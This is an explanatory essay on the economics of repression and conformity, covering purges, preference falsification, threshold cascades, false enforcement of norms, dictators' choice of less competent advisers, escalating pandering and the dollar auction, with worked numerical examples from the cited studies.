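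Stalin remarked that saboteurs disguised themselves by exceeding the plan. According to an anecdote party members told in Moscow in 1931, he preferred loyalty based on fear to loyalty based on conviction, because convictions can change. Montagnes and Wolton conclude that the Great Terror of 1936–38 may have made people work harder but was a poor way to find hidden enemies, the purpose some of Stalin's associates gave for it.

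Their model covers ordinary party members and officials, and a ruler may treat powerful colleagues differently. Matthews (2024), in *Elite Threats and Punitive Violence in Autocratic Regimes*, studied members of the elite in communist Eastern Europe who had lost their posts. Military and security chiefs were more likely than civilians to be detained, which Matthews attributes to their greater ability to stage a coup. Security chiefs were also the most likely to be executed.

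### Why a ruler kills people who pose no threat

In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007) offer a different explanation of mass terror. A democratic politician chooses policies to suit the voters, but a dictator may instead try to change the population by killing large numbers of people. The paper applies this idea to Stalin's three large terror campaigns, using archives of the NKVD, his secret police.

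A calculation shows why such a ruler might kill supporters as well as opponents. Suppose 550 of 1,000 citizens oppose the ruler, who feels safe only if opponents make up no more than half the population. With perfect information, the ruler would kill 100 opponents. If only 70% of the people the police select are opponents, the ruler has to kill 250 people, including 75 supporters. If only 60% are, the total rises to 500, including 200 supporters. Less accurate police therefore lead to more killing, until their choices are no better than random and killing no longer changes the opponents' share of the population.

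Closer supervision did not necessarily make the Soviet police more accurate. In *Transmitting Terror*, Mehmood, Prokhorskoi and Voth found that areas with stronger radio reception had substantially more sentences that the authorities later reversed. NKVD officers in those areas were also more likely to lose their posts or rank, which is consistent with tighter monitoring from above. An officer who feared the next purge would have had good reason to arrest people on weak evidence.

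## Hiding private opinions when dissent is punished

Subordinates facing a purge have to convince a ruler of their loyalty. People in a repressive state or a close-knit group also have to convince each other, because neighbours and colleagues can shun or denounce them. The economist Timur Kuran calls one result preference falsification: publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of expected rewards or punishments. His 1995 book on the subject, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, argues that it makes widely disliked regimes look stable. A minor event can then set off a mass change of sides, according to a description in Econlib's *Why does the adult world seem a lot like high school?*

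### When people switch sides

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the discomfort of lying against the reward for siding with visible opinion. In a simplified version, everyone privately opposes a policy. Whichever side people take in public, they gain 10 points times the share of the population on that side. Supporting the policy means lying, which costs c points. If S is the share of people who publicly support it, a person will join them when

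10S − c > 10(1 − S)

This means S must be above 0.5 + c/20. Someone with a lying cost of 4 therefore has a threshold of 70% and switches once visible support for the policy rises above it. People who switch in this model still think the majority is wrong, unlike people in an informational cascade, who follow the majority because they think it is probably right.

Suppose lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Unanimous support and unanimous opposition are both equilibria, because nobody gains by being the only one to differ. The tipping point between them is about 83% visible support, and visible support can move toward either equilibrium while private opinions stay the same. If a shock cuts visible support to 85%, it recovers to 87.5%, then 94%, then 100%. If the shock cuts it to 80%, it falls to 75%, 62.5%, 31% and then zero.

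A ruler who sees unanimous support can't tell how close it is to collapse. If lying costs ranged up to 9.5 instead of 8, support could still be unanimous, but the tipping point would be about 95%, so a much smaller shock would make it collapse. Kuran applied this idea to the Soviet Union, where people hid their opposition partly because they feared that neighbours would denounce them, although the neighbours were also faking their enthusiasm.

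People may also get used to lying. In a model by Zulfiqar (2026), each lie makes the next one psychologically easier. If practice lowered a person's discomfort with lying from 4 to 2, they would keep pretending until visible support fell to 60% instead of 70%.

### How one person can change the outcome

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in a third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

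If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t, and F gives the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, as it does at 1% in the second crowd. People deciding whether to join a protest against a regime may behave in the same way.

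The example probably exaggerates the importance of one person, because it assumes that everyone acts exactly at their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act a little early or late. At one of the noise levels they use, each person with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining a single rioter, so the riot can easily get past the gap. They found that a little of this randomness made outcomes much more predictable, and that it could start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

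Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so researchers usually infer them from the order in which people joined. Granovetter describes a test by Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted better than simpler methods only when those characteristics explained more than half the variation in thresholds. Even then, it is doubtful that the model could have forecast adoption in advance, because nobody could have measured some of the characteristics beforehand.

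### When only one side can punish

So far, both sides have been able to reward their members. Under a repressive regime, opponents may have nothing to offer each other and no way to punish the regime's supporters. In the first example, opposing the policy then earns nothing, so a person pretends to support it whenever 10S is greater than c. For someone with a lying cost of 4, the threshold falls from 70% to 40%. Visible support grows by a quarter each round from any starting level, so even 1% support becomes unanimous after 21 rounds.

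Threshold models usually give people only two options, whereas *From Peer Pressure to Biased Norms* lets them choose how far to conform. With that choice, one-sided punishment can also make people go too far. Suppose a police chief thinks the government wants between 40 and 60 arrests, with every number equally likely. If the government punishes each extra arrest as heavily as each missing one, the chief should aim for 50. If it punishes each missing arrest three times as heavily as each extra one, the best target is 55, which leaves a 25% chance of making too few. If it never punishes excess, the chief can safely make 60.

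This alone leads to only limited excess, because the chief has no reason to go beyond the most the government could want. But police chiefs may also learn what the government expects by watching each other. If they all make 55 arrests and then treat 55 as the middle of a new range of the same width, they will aim for 60 next time and 65 the time after.

Displays of ethnic identity can become more demanding in a similar way. In *Ethnic Norms and their Transformation through Reputational Cascades*, Kuran (1997) describes norms that people must follow to stay accepted by their ethnic group. People punish each other for breaking these norms partly to establish their own credentials. When one person does more to display an ethnic identity, others may have to do more to protect their reputations, which puts pressure on still others. Kuran calls this process "ethnification".

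A society with little ethnic activity tends to stay that way, but if something overcomes this tendency, the change can be massive. Two societies that differ only slightly can therefore end up with very different levels of ethnic activity. Kuran concludes that ethnic fears and hatreds are by-products of ethnification rather than its main source. Theories of ethnic outbidding, by contrast, often assume that the groups' interests are incompatible.

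### Punishing others to look sincere

Fear explains why people obey a norm they dislike, but not why they would punish others for breaking it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, use the term "false enforcement" for pressing others to follow a norm that one privately rejects. They suggest that people do this because obedience alone looks suspicious. True believers distrust people who obey only under pressure, because such people may stop when nobody is watching. Someone who also criticizes offenders seems sincere.

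They simulated a population of 1,000, in most runs giving each person eight neighbours. A few true believers always obeyed the norm, and put pressure on others if too many neighbours were breaking it. Everyone else privately opposed the norm, with a strength of conviction between 0 and 0.38. Let N be the share of a person's neighbours who are enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing its opposite. An opponent of the norm

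- obeys it if N is greater than the person's conviction
- also enforces it if N is greater than that conviction plus 0.125, the added cost of enforcement.

If three of an opponent's eight neighbours enforce the norm, N is 0.375. That is enough to make almost all opponents obey the norm and about two-thirds of them enforce it too. These new enforcers pressure their own neighbours, so the norm spreads. Whether it spreads this way depends on who can see whom.

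| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | Enforcement spreads only if about a third of the population are true believers |
| Eight neighbours each, five true believers scattered at random | Enforcement does not spread |
| Eight neighbours each, a few true believers clustered together | Nearly everyone obeys and enforces the norm |
| More than 1% of ties replaced with random ones | Enforcement spreads less often and less far |
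| More than 10% of ties replaced with random ones | Enforcement does not spread |

When everyone sees everyone, five true believers make up only 0.5% of the people anyone observes, and even the least committed opponent won't enforce the norm unless N is above 12.5%. Three believers in a neighbourhood of eight easily exceed that. Random ties weaken the effect because they leave nearby people with fewer neighbours in common, so an opponent is less likely to face several enforcers at once. They also give people a more accurate picture of how unpopular the norm is.

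Once enforcement has spread, the true believers can stop enforcing the norm, because people who privately oppose it enforce it on each other. The norm can collapse if those opponents come to believe in it. They no longer have to prove their sincerity, so they stop pressing others to comply, and those others can then stop complying. In one run, two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply.

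A field study by Kitts (2003), which Centola and colleagues cite, raises some doubt about the role of local ties. Students in five vegetarian housing cooperatives overestimated support for dietary rules that members enforced in public but broke in private. That fits the theory, but local ties made the students' estimates more accurate, because people admitted their lapses to close friends. In the simulation, people can see what their neighbours do but can't confide in them.

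### Tests with wine and nonsense

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested whether real people enforce opinions they don't hold. In the first experiment, 52 students tasted three wines. The first two were identical, and the third contained vinegar. Before rating the wines, each student saw the ratings of four supposed fellow tasters, who were simulated by a computer. All four praised the first wine and rated the second even lower than the one with vinegar. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster rated the first two equally.

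Of the 51 students whose data were not lost in a computer crash, 27 agreed with the group and rated the second wine below the first. The students then graded each other's tasting ability, in public or in private. These 27 gave the dissenter lower grades than the other tasters in public, but higher grades in private. Some of them may honestly have preferred the first wine, since 11 students rated the second one higher despite the group's opinion. But Willer and colleagues assigned students to the public or private setting at random, so such a preference would not explain why the grades differed between the two settings.

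In a second experiment, students rated an unintelligible passage from a hoax article, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. The 16 students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 out of 4. The 60 who rated it publicly, after seeing four others praise it, gave it an average of 2.73. Again, students who had joined in the praise marked down a lone critic in public, but in private they graded the critic about the same as everyone else.

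In the third experiment, 45 students guessed what someone who had publicly praised the passage really thought of it. Their average guess was 7.7 out of 10 when that person had given a critic of the passage a low mark for competence, and 6.3 when the person had given the critic and a fellow admirer equal marks. Criticizing a dissenter therefore made the praise look more sincere. Yet *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, by Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, summarizes the theory as saying that an enforcer is more likely than others to have broken the norm in private.

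People may need some doubt about their own judgment before they will go along with a group. In a pilot with 18 students, the group praised the wine containing vinegar, but the students still rated it below the untainted wine. Enforcement also required no sacrifice in these experiments, and people might do less of it if it did. On the other hand, the participants were strangers, and members of a close group may have more reason to prove their sincerity.

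### Loyalty trials in two places

Reul and Bhavnani (2023), in *How Loyalty Trials Shape Allegiance to Political Order*, use "loyalty trial" to mean any process that identifies people as disloyal, from a court case to a neighbour's denunciation. Such a process can accuse loyal people or miss disloyal ones. In their simulation, people risk an accusation if their apparent loyalty falls below the demanded level by more than others will tolerate. The table shows how they represented two real cases, with loyalty on a scale from 0 to 1.

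| | East Germany, 1971–1989 | Palestinian territories, 2000–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty the authorities demanded | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Private loyalty of most people | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| How loyal those people appeared | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average shortfall tolerated | 0 | 0.1 |
| Result in the simulation | Disloyalty spread | Loyalty grew |

A typical East German was loyal enough but appeared barely loyal enough, so a small misjudgment could lead to an accusation. A typical Palestinian would have had to appear much less loyal to be accused.

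An accusation changes a person's private loyalty i according to the loyalty demanded, λ:

new loyalty = i − i(λ − i)

With λ at 0.7, a falsely accused person rises from 0.8 to 0.88, while a disloyal person falls from 0.5 to 0.40. False accusations can therefore make their victims try harder to prove their loyalty. But they also make everyone more tolerant of apparent disloyalty, so more people get away with actual disloyalty and others copy them. In the East German simulation, the second effect was stronger, and even the largest rewards and punishments available to the authorities could not stop disloyalty from spreading. In the Palestinian case, weaker rewards for loyalty could have produced the same result.

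In one case from the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, two engineers asked to visit relatives in West Berlin, and the authorities responded by refusing them permission to travel for work. The couple then applied to emigrate, and the authorities tried several times to dissuade them before letting them go.

The simulation is weaker evidence than such cases may suggest. Reul and Bhavnani chose its values to represent what they had learned about each place, and nobody has reliable figures for how many people were secretly disloyal. They note that even diligent officials tended to hide both false accusations and missed defectors to justify their work.

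## Why superiors choose loyal, biased or zealous subordinates

A superior who is unhappy with what subordinates do can change their rewards or replace them. Superiors do not always choose able people who share their aims. Rulers often surround themselves with mediocrities, and a ruler who fears betrayal may have good reason to avoid able subordinates. Good agencies employ people with strong views of their own, and a superior who mainly needs hard work may gain from that bias.

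### Why a ruler might want a worse adviser

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler who relies on an adviser, or vizier, to recognize threats. A competent vizier can tell which plotters are likely to succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. Rulers, especially weak ones, may therefore prefer a mediocre one.

The adviser's choice is simpler in a later working paper by Egorov and Sonin (2023), *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* The ruler is vulnerable to a challenger with probability q. A precaution that costs C guarantees survival, but the ruler doesn't know when it is needed. The adviser always notices real danger but sometimes sees danger where there is none. Competence, θ, is the share of safe situations that the adviser recognizes as safe.

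An adviser who sees danger can report it and earn a wage w, or say that all is well. If the ruler then falls, the challenger pays the adviser a reward R. If the ruler survives, the adviser suffers a punishment π. Betrayal pays when

R > w + (1 − θ) × ((1 − q)/q) × (w + π)

Suppose q is 25%, w is 1 and π is 4. An adviser who is never wrong will betray the ruler for any reward above 1. An adviser who recognizes only 40% of safe situations will do so only for a reward above 10, because nearly two-thirds of this adviser's alarms are false, and lying after a false alarm leads to punishment.

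The ruler doesn't know what the challenger has offered. In the table, the rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, and the precaution costs 1. The last two columns show the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of falling, for a ruler who follows the advice.

| Safe situations the adviser recognizes | Chance of betrayal when the adviser sees danger | Chance that the ruler falls | How often the ruler takes the precaution | Average loss if falling costs 5 | Average loss if falling costs 20 |
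|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 18% | 7% | 0.97 | 3.65 |
| 70% | 16% | 4% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 4% | 0.9% | 68% | 0.72 | 0.85 |

If the ruler loses 5 by falling from power, the ruler does best with the adviser in the middle row. If the loss is 20, perhaps because the successor will execute the ruler, the ruler does best with the worst adviser. The ruler would then do much worse by following the perfect expert than by having no adviser and taking the precaution every time, which is a loss of 1.

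Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for choosing someone less able. As Egorov and Sonin noted in 2011, a ruler can punish a traitor only if the ruler survives. In the formula, the punishment π is multiplied by 1 − θ, so no threat deters an adviser who is certain that the ruler will fall. A higher wage does deter such an adviser, but the ruler must pay it even when nobody is plotting.

One of the two economists called the original a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise estimates or forecasts.

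### People with nowhere else to go

Able people may also be less loyal because they have better prospects elsewhere. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who performs a task, such as running economic policy, and chooses how loyal to be. The subordinate's loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. A new ruler would probably want to keep an able economic official, so that official loses less if the present ruler falls.

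For example, suppose a subordinate earns 10 if the ruler survives. Under a successor, an able subordinate would earn 6 and a mediocre one 2. If giving the ruler a survival probability of s costs the subordinate 5s² in effort and risk, the best choice is

s = (10 − earnings under a successor) / 10

The ruler has a 40% chance of survival with the able subordinate and an 80% chance with the mediocre one. To have an 80% chance with the able one, the ruler would have to raise the wage to 14. Unlike the vizier, the able subordinate is dangerous even without special knowledge of the ruler's weaknesses.

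Poor career prospects can make people willing to serve, as a study of Argentina shows. Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, used data on all 4,287 officers who served there between 1975 and 1983. According to DW, the officers' graduation ranks, promotions and retirements showed that those who performed worse faced a greater risk of dismissal and were more likely to join the secret police. These officers were trying to rescue stalled careers, whereas the distrusted officials in China and Italy had to clear themselves of suspicion.

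This fits Zakharov's idea that people with few alternatives are easier to keep. But it mainly explains why weak officers wanted the work. It doesn't show that Argentina's rulers turned down better officers for fear of betrayal, which the vizier model predicts.

A ruler with another reason to trust someone can afford to promote ability, as may have happened with China's well-connected provincial leaders.

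### When bias makes people work harder

Ministers and managers have less reason to fear capable subordinates who can't overthrow them. Their difficulty is getting subordinates to investigate, learn or carry out a plan properly when nobody can observe the effort. Several models show that superiors who want good decisions may then do better with people whose views differ from their own.

Prendergast, whose earlier model explained yes-men, argued in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that officials who work because they care about the job should often be biased. The best direction of bias depends on what their clients want. A patient and a health service both want the right treatment, so a nurse who cares unusually strongly about patients will work harder to find it. But almost everyone who applies for a visa wants one, whether or not they qualify, so an official who is somewhat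 hostile to applicants will work harder to find those who don't qualify. Letting people choose their own jobs may not produce the right bias, because a job can attract both the people the employer most wants to hire and those it least wants.

Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) models officials who must invest in expertise before they can be useful. Zealots care about policy, while slackers don't. A legislature can encourage zealots to learn by giving them discretion over policy, but slackers don't value discretion. An expert bureaucracy therefore tends to be politicized.

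Suppose the legislature's uninformed choice misses its best policy by an average squared distance of 100. An expert zealot knows the best policy but sets policy 6 points away from it, in the direction they favour, which gives a squared distance of 36. The legislature gains by delegating to this zealot, but would lose by delegating to one whose preferred policy was more than 10 points away.

In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Che and Kartik considered an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different prior. Say a minister thinks the best tax rate is 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the expected squared error of choosing 20% is 100. An adviser who agrees expects conclusive research to remove that error. An adviser who thinks the best rate is 30%, with the same uncertainty, expects it to remove an error of 200, because without evidence the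 minister will choose 20%. The adviser who disagrees therefore expects to gain twice as much from research and will do more of it.

The drawback is that evidence is seldom conclusive, so an adviser who finds something that would move the minister further from 30% may claim to have found nothing. The minister will then become suspicious when the adviser reports nothing, which gives the adviser another reason to keep looking for evidence to show. Unlike Prendergast's yes-man, this adviser cares about the decision itself rather than a bonus. If the minister rewarded agreement, the same disagreement would lead the adviser to flatter the minister instead of doing research.

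In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) model a boss who chooses a project and a subordinate who then carries it out. The boss may have evidence that the subordinate hasn't seen. If both like project A, the boss may choose it whatever the evidence favours. A subordinate who prefers project B will work hard on A only if convinced that it is good, so the boss has more reason to follow the evidence.

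For example, suppose a project's chance of success is its quality times the subordinate's effort. Quality is 0.8 if the evidence favours the project and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the evidence is equally likely to favour A or B. Effort equals the quality the subordinate expects, multiplied by 1.2 for a project they like and 0.8 for one they don't. The boss values a success with A twice as much as a success with B.

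With a like-minded subordinate, the boss always chooses A, and 51% of projects succeed. With a dissenter, the boss follows the evidence, and an average of 64% succeed, even though the dissenter puts less effort into A. If the evidence hardly mattered, that lost effort would outweigh the gain from dissent.

| Model | Effort the superior needs | Who makes the decision | Cost of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
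| Prendergast (2007) | Investigating cases | The official | Some cases decided too generously or too harshly |
| Gailmard and Patty | Acquiring expertise | The official | Policy closer to the official's own preference |
| Che and Kartik | Finding evidence | The superior | Evidence withheld |
| Landier and colleagues | Carrying out a project | The superior | Less effort on projects the subordinate dislikes |

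All four models assume that bias can damage a decision but not remove the superior from power. They also give the superior a reason to limit the bias. For example, a legislature that gains from a zealot 6 points from its own position has no reason to look for one 60 points away.

### When incompetence is the greater danger

The vizier model may also understate what a ruler loses by avoiding able people. *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Shih, Zhang and Liu, reaches the opposite conclusion from Egorov and Sonin. In its model, any lieutenant can handle a weak threat, but a strong one destroys the regime unless the lieutenant is highly skilled. The ruler learns a lieutenant's skill only after seeing them handle a threat.

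If 30% of threats are strong, a regime with a low-skilled lieutenant has a 70% chance of surviving the next threat. If half of all possible replacements are highly skilled, replacing the lieutenant raises that chance to 85%. The ruler should therefore purge a lieutenant who turns out to be low-skilled. A lieutenant known to be highly skilled protects the regime better than either, but gains followers and control over institutions with each threat they overcome, and may eventually be strong enough to stage a coup.

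The outcome depends partly on how often threats arise. If the ruler and lieutenant each have a skill the other will need, both may refrain from attacking each other, and the regime can be stable even with very weak institutions. Otherwise the result may be a purge, a coup or a civil war.

The two models differ mainly in what a ruler can do without talent. Egorov and Sonin's ruler can always buy safety at a cost of C, so a poor adviser only adds to his costs. In the model of Shih and colleagues, no precaution can replace a skilled lieutenant against a strong threat. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who put incompetent loyalists in crucial posts and whose government collapsed within three weeks of the American-led invasion in 2003. A ruler who mostly fears plots at home may well make the same choice and regret it when a foreign army invades.

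### How repression leads to worse advice

Egorov and Sonin's 2023 paper puts the adviser's choice into a longer struggle for power. Whoever wins decides whether to repress the loser, for example by execution. A loser who is spared may return to power later. The process they call degenerate autocracy then works as follows:

1. The ruler represses a defeated opponent, which makes a challenge in the next period less likely.
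2. The ruler now has a reputation for repression. Anyone who overthrows this ruler will expect the same treatment if the ruler ever returns, and so has a reason to strike first.
3. Losing power is now much more dangerous, so the ruler chooses a less competent adviser, who is less likely to betray them.
4. The ruler receives worse information and makes worse decisions.
5. Because the bad reputation is permanent, showing mercy to the next opponent would not restore it. The ruler represses again.

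In the worked example, the ruler switches from the 70% adviser to the 40% one when the penalty for losing power rises from 5 to 20. The ruler then takes the precaution 68% of the time, although danger is present only 25% of the time.

The cycle can continue indefinitely, but the quality of advisers drops only once and then stays at the lower level, because a ruler either has a reputation for repression or doesn't. Egorov and Sonin note that in an earlier model of theirs, which counts past acts of repression but leaves out the choice of adviser, the probability of further repression can keep rising for any fixed number of periods.

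The link to disasters such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine is less well supported. In the example, the ruler with more to lose is less likely to fall (0.9% instead of 4%) but takes needless precautions. In a revised version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), advisers can overlook real dangers as well as raise false alarms. Even then, a ruler who is free to choose the adviser would not accept a greater risk of losing a given challenge when the stakes are higher. Egorov and Sonin argue that the same incompetent advisers also give bad advice on matters where betrayal isn't an option, including some wars. This is plausible, but the formal model doesn't include those decisions.

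Egorov and Sonin's historical evidence is suggestive. Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and before the invasion of Ukraine he ignored experts who did not fully support it. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* reports that only a few people close to Putin were still involved in decisions, and that they acted like yes-men. But yes-men may know the truth and hide it, whereas the advisers in step 4 don't know it. Egorov and Sonin also cite evidence that autocrats' policies get worse towards the end of their rule, but this decline could have other causes, such as age or isolation.

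### What could break the cycle

The outcome depends mostly on what winners expect to happen if they later lose. A winner who expects to be killed after losing, whatever they do now, has no reason to spare losers, so universal repression is always an equilibrium. Under some conditions, there is also an equilibrium in which winners spare losers. They then have less to fear from defeat and appoint abler advisers. Such restraint occurred in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once.

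In a third kind of equilibrium, restraint and repression alternate. In this equilibrium, the death of a politician with a bad reputation can end a period of repression, because the next two rivals may both have clean records. If everyone expects all politicians to repress their rivals, a death changes little, since newcomers will repress each other too.

Restraint is easier to sustain if repression does little to prevent new challenges. It is also easier if repressed losers suffer more, because a reputation for repression is then more dangerous. Shih and colleagues, by contrast, find that a credible promise of good treatment for losers who didn't start the fight makes rulers less likely to purge talented lieutenants. They suggest that Deng Xiaoping's generous retirement benefits for senior officials, even purged ones, helped keep Chinese politics relatively stable. In Egorov and Sonin's model,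 a milder fate for losers would lower the stakes and so favour abler advisers, but it would also give rulers less reason to avoid a reputation for repression.

A ruler can also appoint a council instead of a single adviser. Egorov and Sonin show that each member will then demand a larger reward for betrayal, because the others may stay loyal and the plot may fail. The ruler can therefore appoint more competent people, although he will still choose less competent ones when the stakes are higher. Less repression should lead to more competent appointments, and they cite Spain, where Franco's technocratic reforms of 1957–59 followed a drastic fall in repression.

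## Conditions under which pandering escalates without limit

A ruler with a reputation for repression may end up with worse advisers, but in the degenerate-autocracy model their quality drops only once. Most of the other processes described so far also stop at some point. Two simplified models, which are illustrations and not published results, can show what would keep such a process going. Both use arbitrary units for extremity.

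### When rivals respond to each other

Suppose several officials are carrying out a harsh measure. Each would do a units if the others did nothing, and adds b units for every unit the others do on average:

own level = a + b × rivals' average

If they all settle at the same level x, then x = a + bx, so

x = a / (1 − b)

This resting point exists only if b is below 1. The table shows what happens when a is 10 and everyone starts at 10.

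| b | Level after ten rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 86 | 200 |
| 1 | 110 | None |
| 1.1 | 185 | None |

Even after ten rounds, 0.95 and 1 are hard to tell apart.

b can be interpreted as the weight that officials give to the competition. Suppose each official would prefer to do 10 units but also wants to do 10 more than the rivals. Officials who weigh the two aims equally have a b of 0.5, and those who put 90% of the weight on staying ahead have a b of 0.9. b reaches 1 when they care only about staying ahead, and it can exceed 1 if they want to be ahead by a percentage rather than a fixed number of units.

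Pandering can escalate without limit only if an extra unit of it becomes more valuable to an official when rivals pander more. Rewarding officials for beating their rivals doesn't guarantee this. If a superior pays a fixed bonus for each unit by which an official is ahead, an extra unit is worth the same whatever the rivals do, so the official doesn't respond to their pandering and b is zero.

Escalation can also stop if the cost of each extra unit of pandering rises fast enough. Suppose an official who has already done x units gains 10 plus the rivals' average from doing one more. If that unit costs x, b is 1 and the levels never settle. If it costs x²/10, officials still start at 10, but their levels then rise to 14.1, 15.5 and 16.0, and settle at about 16.2.

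### When the superior's position moves

Escalation doesn't need rivals. Suppose a subordinate always delivers m units more than the superior's current position p, and the superior then moves a fraction w of the way towards what the subordinate delivered:

new position = p + wm

If the subordinate always recommends a position 4 units beyond the superior's (m = 4), and the superior moves a quarter of the way towards it each round (w = 1/4), the superior's position rises by 1 unit per round without limit. A 4-unit lead may look like ordinary eagerness, but after 50 rounds the superior has moved 50 units. A yes-man who only agrees has an m of zero and causes no drift.

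Now suppose the superior gives some weight r each round to a fixed standard, such as a legal limit or an honest measurement of results:

new position = (1 − r)(p + wm) + r × standard

The drift then stops (1 − r)wm/r above the standard. If wm is 1, a weight r of 10% stops it 9 units above the standard, and a weight of 1% stops it 99 units above. Even a slight pull towards a fixed standard prevents unlimited drift, but the stopping point may be too far above the standard for the limit to help much in practice.

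### Six conditions

These calculations suggest six conditions that favour runaway escalation.

1. Going further than others brings a reward, and the reward for an extra unit grows as rivals do more.
2. The costs to the person deciding do not rise fast enough to outweigh that reward.
3. The target follows the agents, because the superior or audience comes to expect what they have already delivered.
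4. Nobody checks outcomes against a fixed standard.
5. The superior punishes restraint but not excess. An official who is unsure what the superior wants then does best to err on the high side, which keeps m above zero.
6. More extreme people replace moderate ones.

Rivals can produce runaway escalation when only the first two of the six conditions hold. A single subordinate can produce it if the target follows, nobody applies a fixed standard, excess goes unpunished, and the work doesn't become so hard that m shrinks to zero.

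Replacing officials can also escalate pandering, even if no individual becomes more extreme. Suppose officials' extremity is spread evenly from 0 to 20 units, and a ruler dismisses the more moderate half. The average then rises from 10 to 15. If newcomers come from the original range, repeated dismissals can never push the average above 20. But if newcomers model themselves on the survivors, with the original spread around the new average, each purge raises the average by another 5.

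The historian Ian Kershaw described rivals in Nazi Germany who were all moving in the same direction. In the moving-target model, removing those rivals might slow the drift by reducing m, but would stop it only if rivalry was the only reason subordinates went beyond the superior's position.

### A dollar that sells for more than a dollar

The dollar auction, which the game theorist Martin Shubik introduced in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971), has some of these features. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents and two players have reached 95 cents and $1. The player at 95 cents will lose all of it by stopping, but would lose only 5 cents by raising to $1.05 if the other player then gave up. After that raise, the other player faces the same choice.

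*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes Shubik as writing that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. He advised holding the auction at a party, when spirits were high.

To stay in the game, a player must always bid 5 cents more than the rival, so b is 1. Costs don't slow the bidding either, because a player has lost the earlier bids whatever happens, and each new bid adds 10 cents to the player's own payment whether the price is 20 cents or $20.

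In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) show that even rational players may keep raising their bids. In one equilibrium between two bidders, whoever is behind raises 90% of the time, however high the price. Raising therefore costs 10 cents for a 10% chance of winning the dollar immediately, which is a fair gamble. Once the bids stand at 5 and 10 cents, about 14% of these contests will go past a dollar. Every contest ends eventually, but the bidding has no upper limit. Even so, the auctioneer's expected revenue from the whole auction is at most a dollar in every equilibrium, contrary to Shubik's conjecture.

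A spending limit prevents escalation in the dollar auction if both players know it and reason backwards from it, even though neither bids near it. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, calculated that if each player has $2.50, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should not bid. A player at $1.55 could jump to $2.50, paying 95 cents more for a certain dollar, so the rival would give up. A player at 60 cents could jump to $1.55 for the same reason. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) argues that such conclusions don't carry over to a game with no limit.

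Real players don't always reason that way. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) mentions a class in which the winner paid $54 for a $20 bill and another case in which the price reached $2,000. In the paper's own experiment, 48 people competed for a prize worth one euro, and teams of two bid less than individuals did.

People may remember the classroom stories because they are unusual. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports a similar auction with 1,395 people in 1,033 pairs, about two-thirds of which consisted of one person and an AI agent. Each pair competed 30 times for 100 points. The median pair's average closing price was 50 points, but 14% of pairs averaged more than 100 and 4% averaged at least 200. Prices fell as players gained experience. In 15% of the all-human pairs, both players finished with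 a profit, sometimes by taking turns to win at low prices.

The fear of losing an earlier bid explains only part of this behaviour. For the typical participant, just over half of what they added to the price came from raising their own bid while already in the lead. Leaders did this less often around 100 points, where the player who was behind usually pushed the price past the value of the prize.

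### Praise that everyone discounts

Exaggerated claims can also grow large without deceiving the people they are meant to impress. Suppose referees rate students for employers, and each extra point in an employer's estimate is worth 1 to the referee. A lie of d points costs the referee kd²/2, perhaps in guilt or the risk of exposure, so making it one point larger costs about kd. Employers subtract the usual exaggeration, but an extra point of praise still raises their estimate by a point. Referees therefore exaggerate until kd equals 1, which gives

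exaggeration = 1 / k

If k is 0.1, referees give a student who deserves 60 a score of 70, and employers correctly infer 60. If a referee honestly wrote 60, employers would infer 50. If k is 0.01, referees exaggerate by 100 points.

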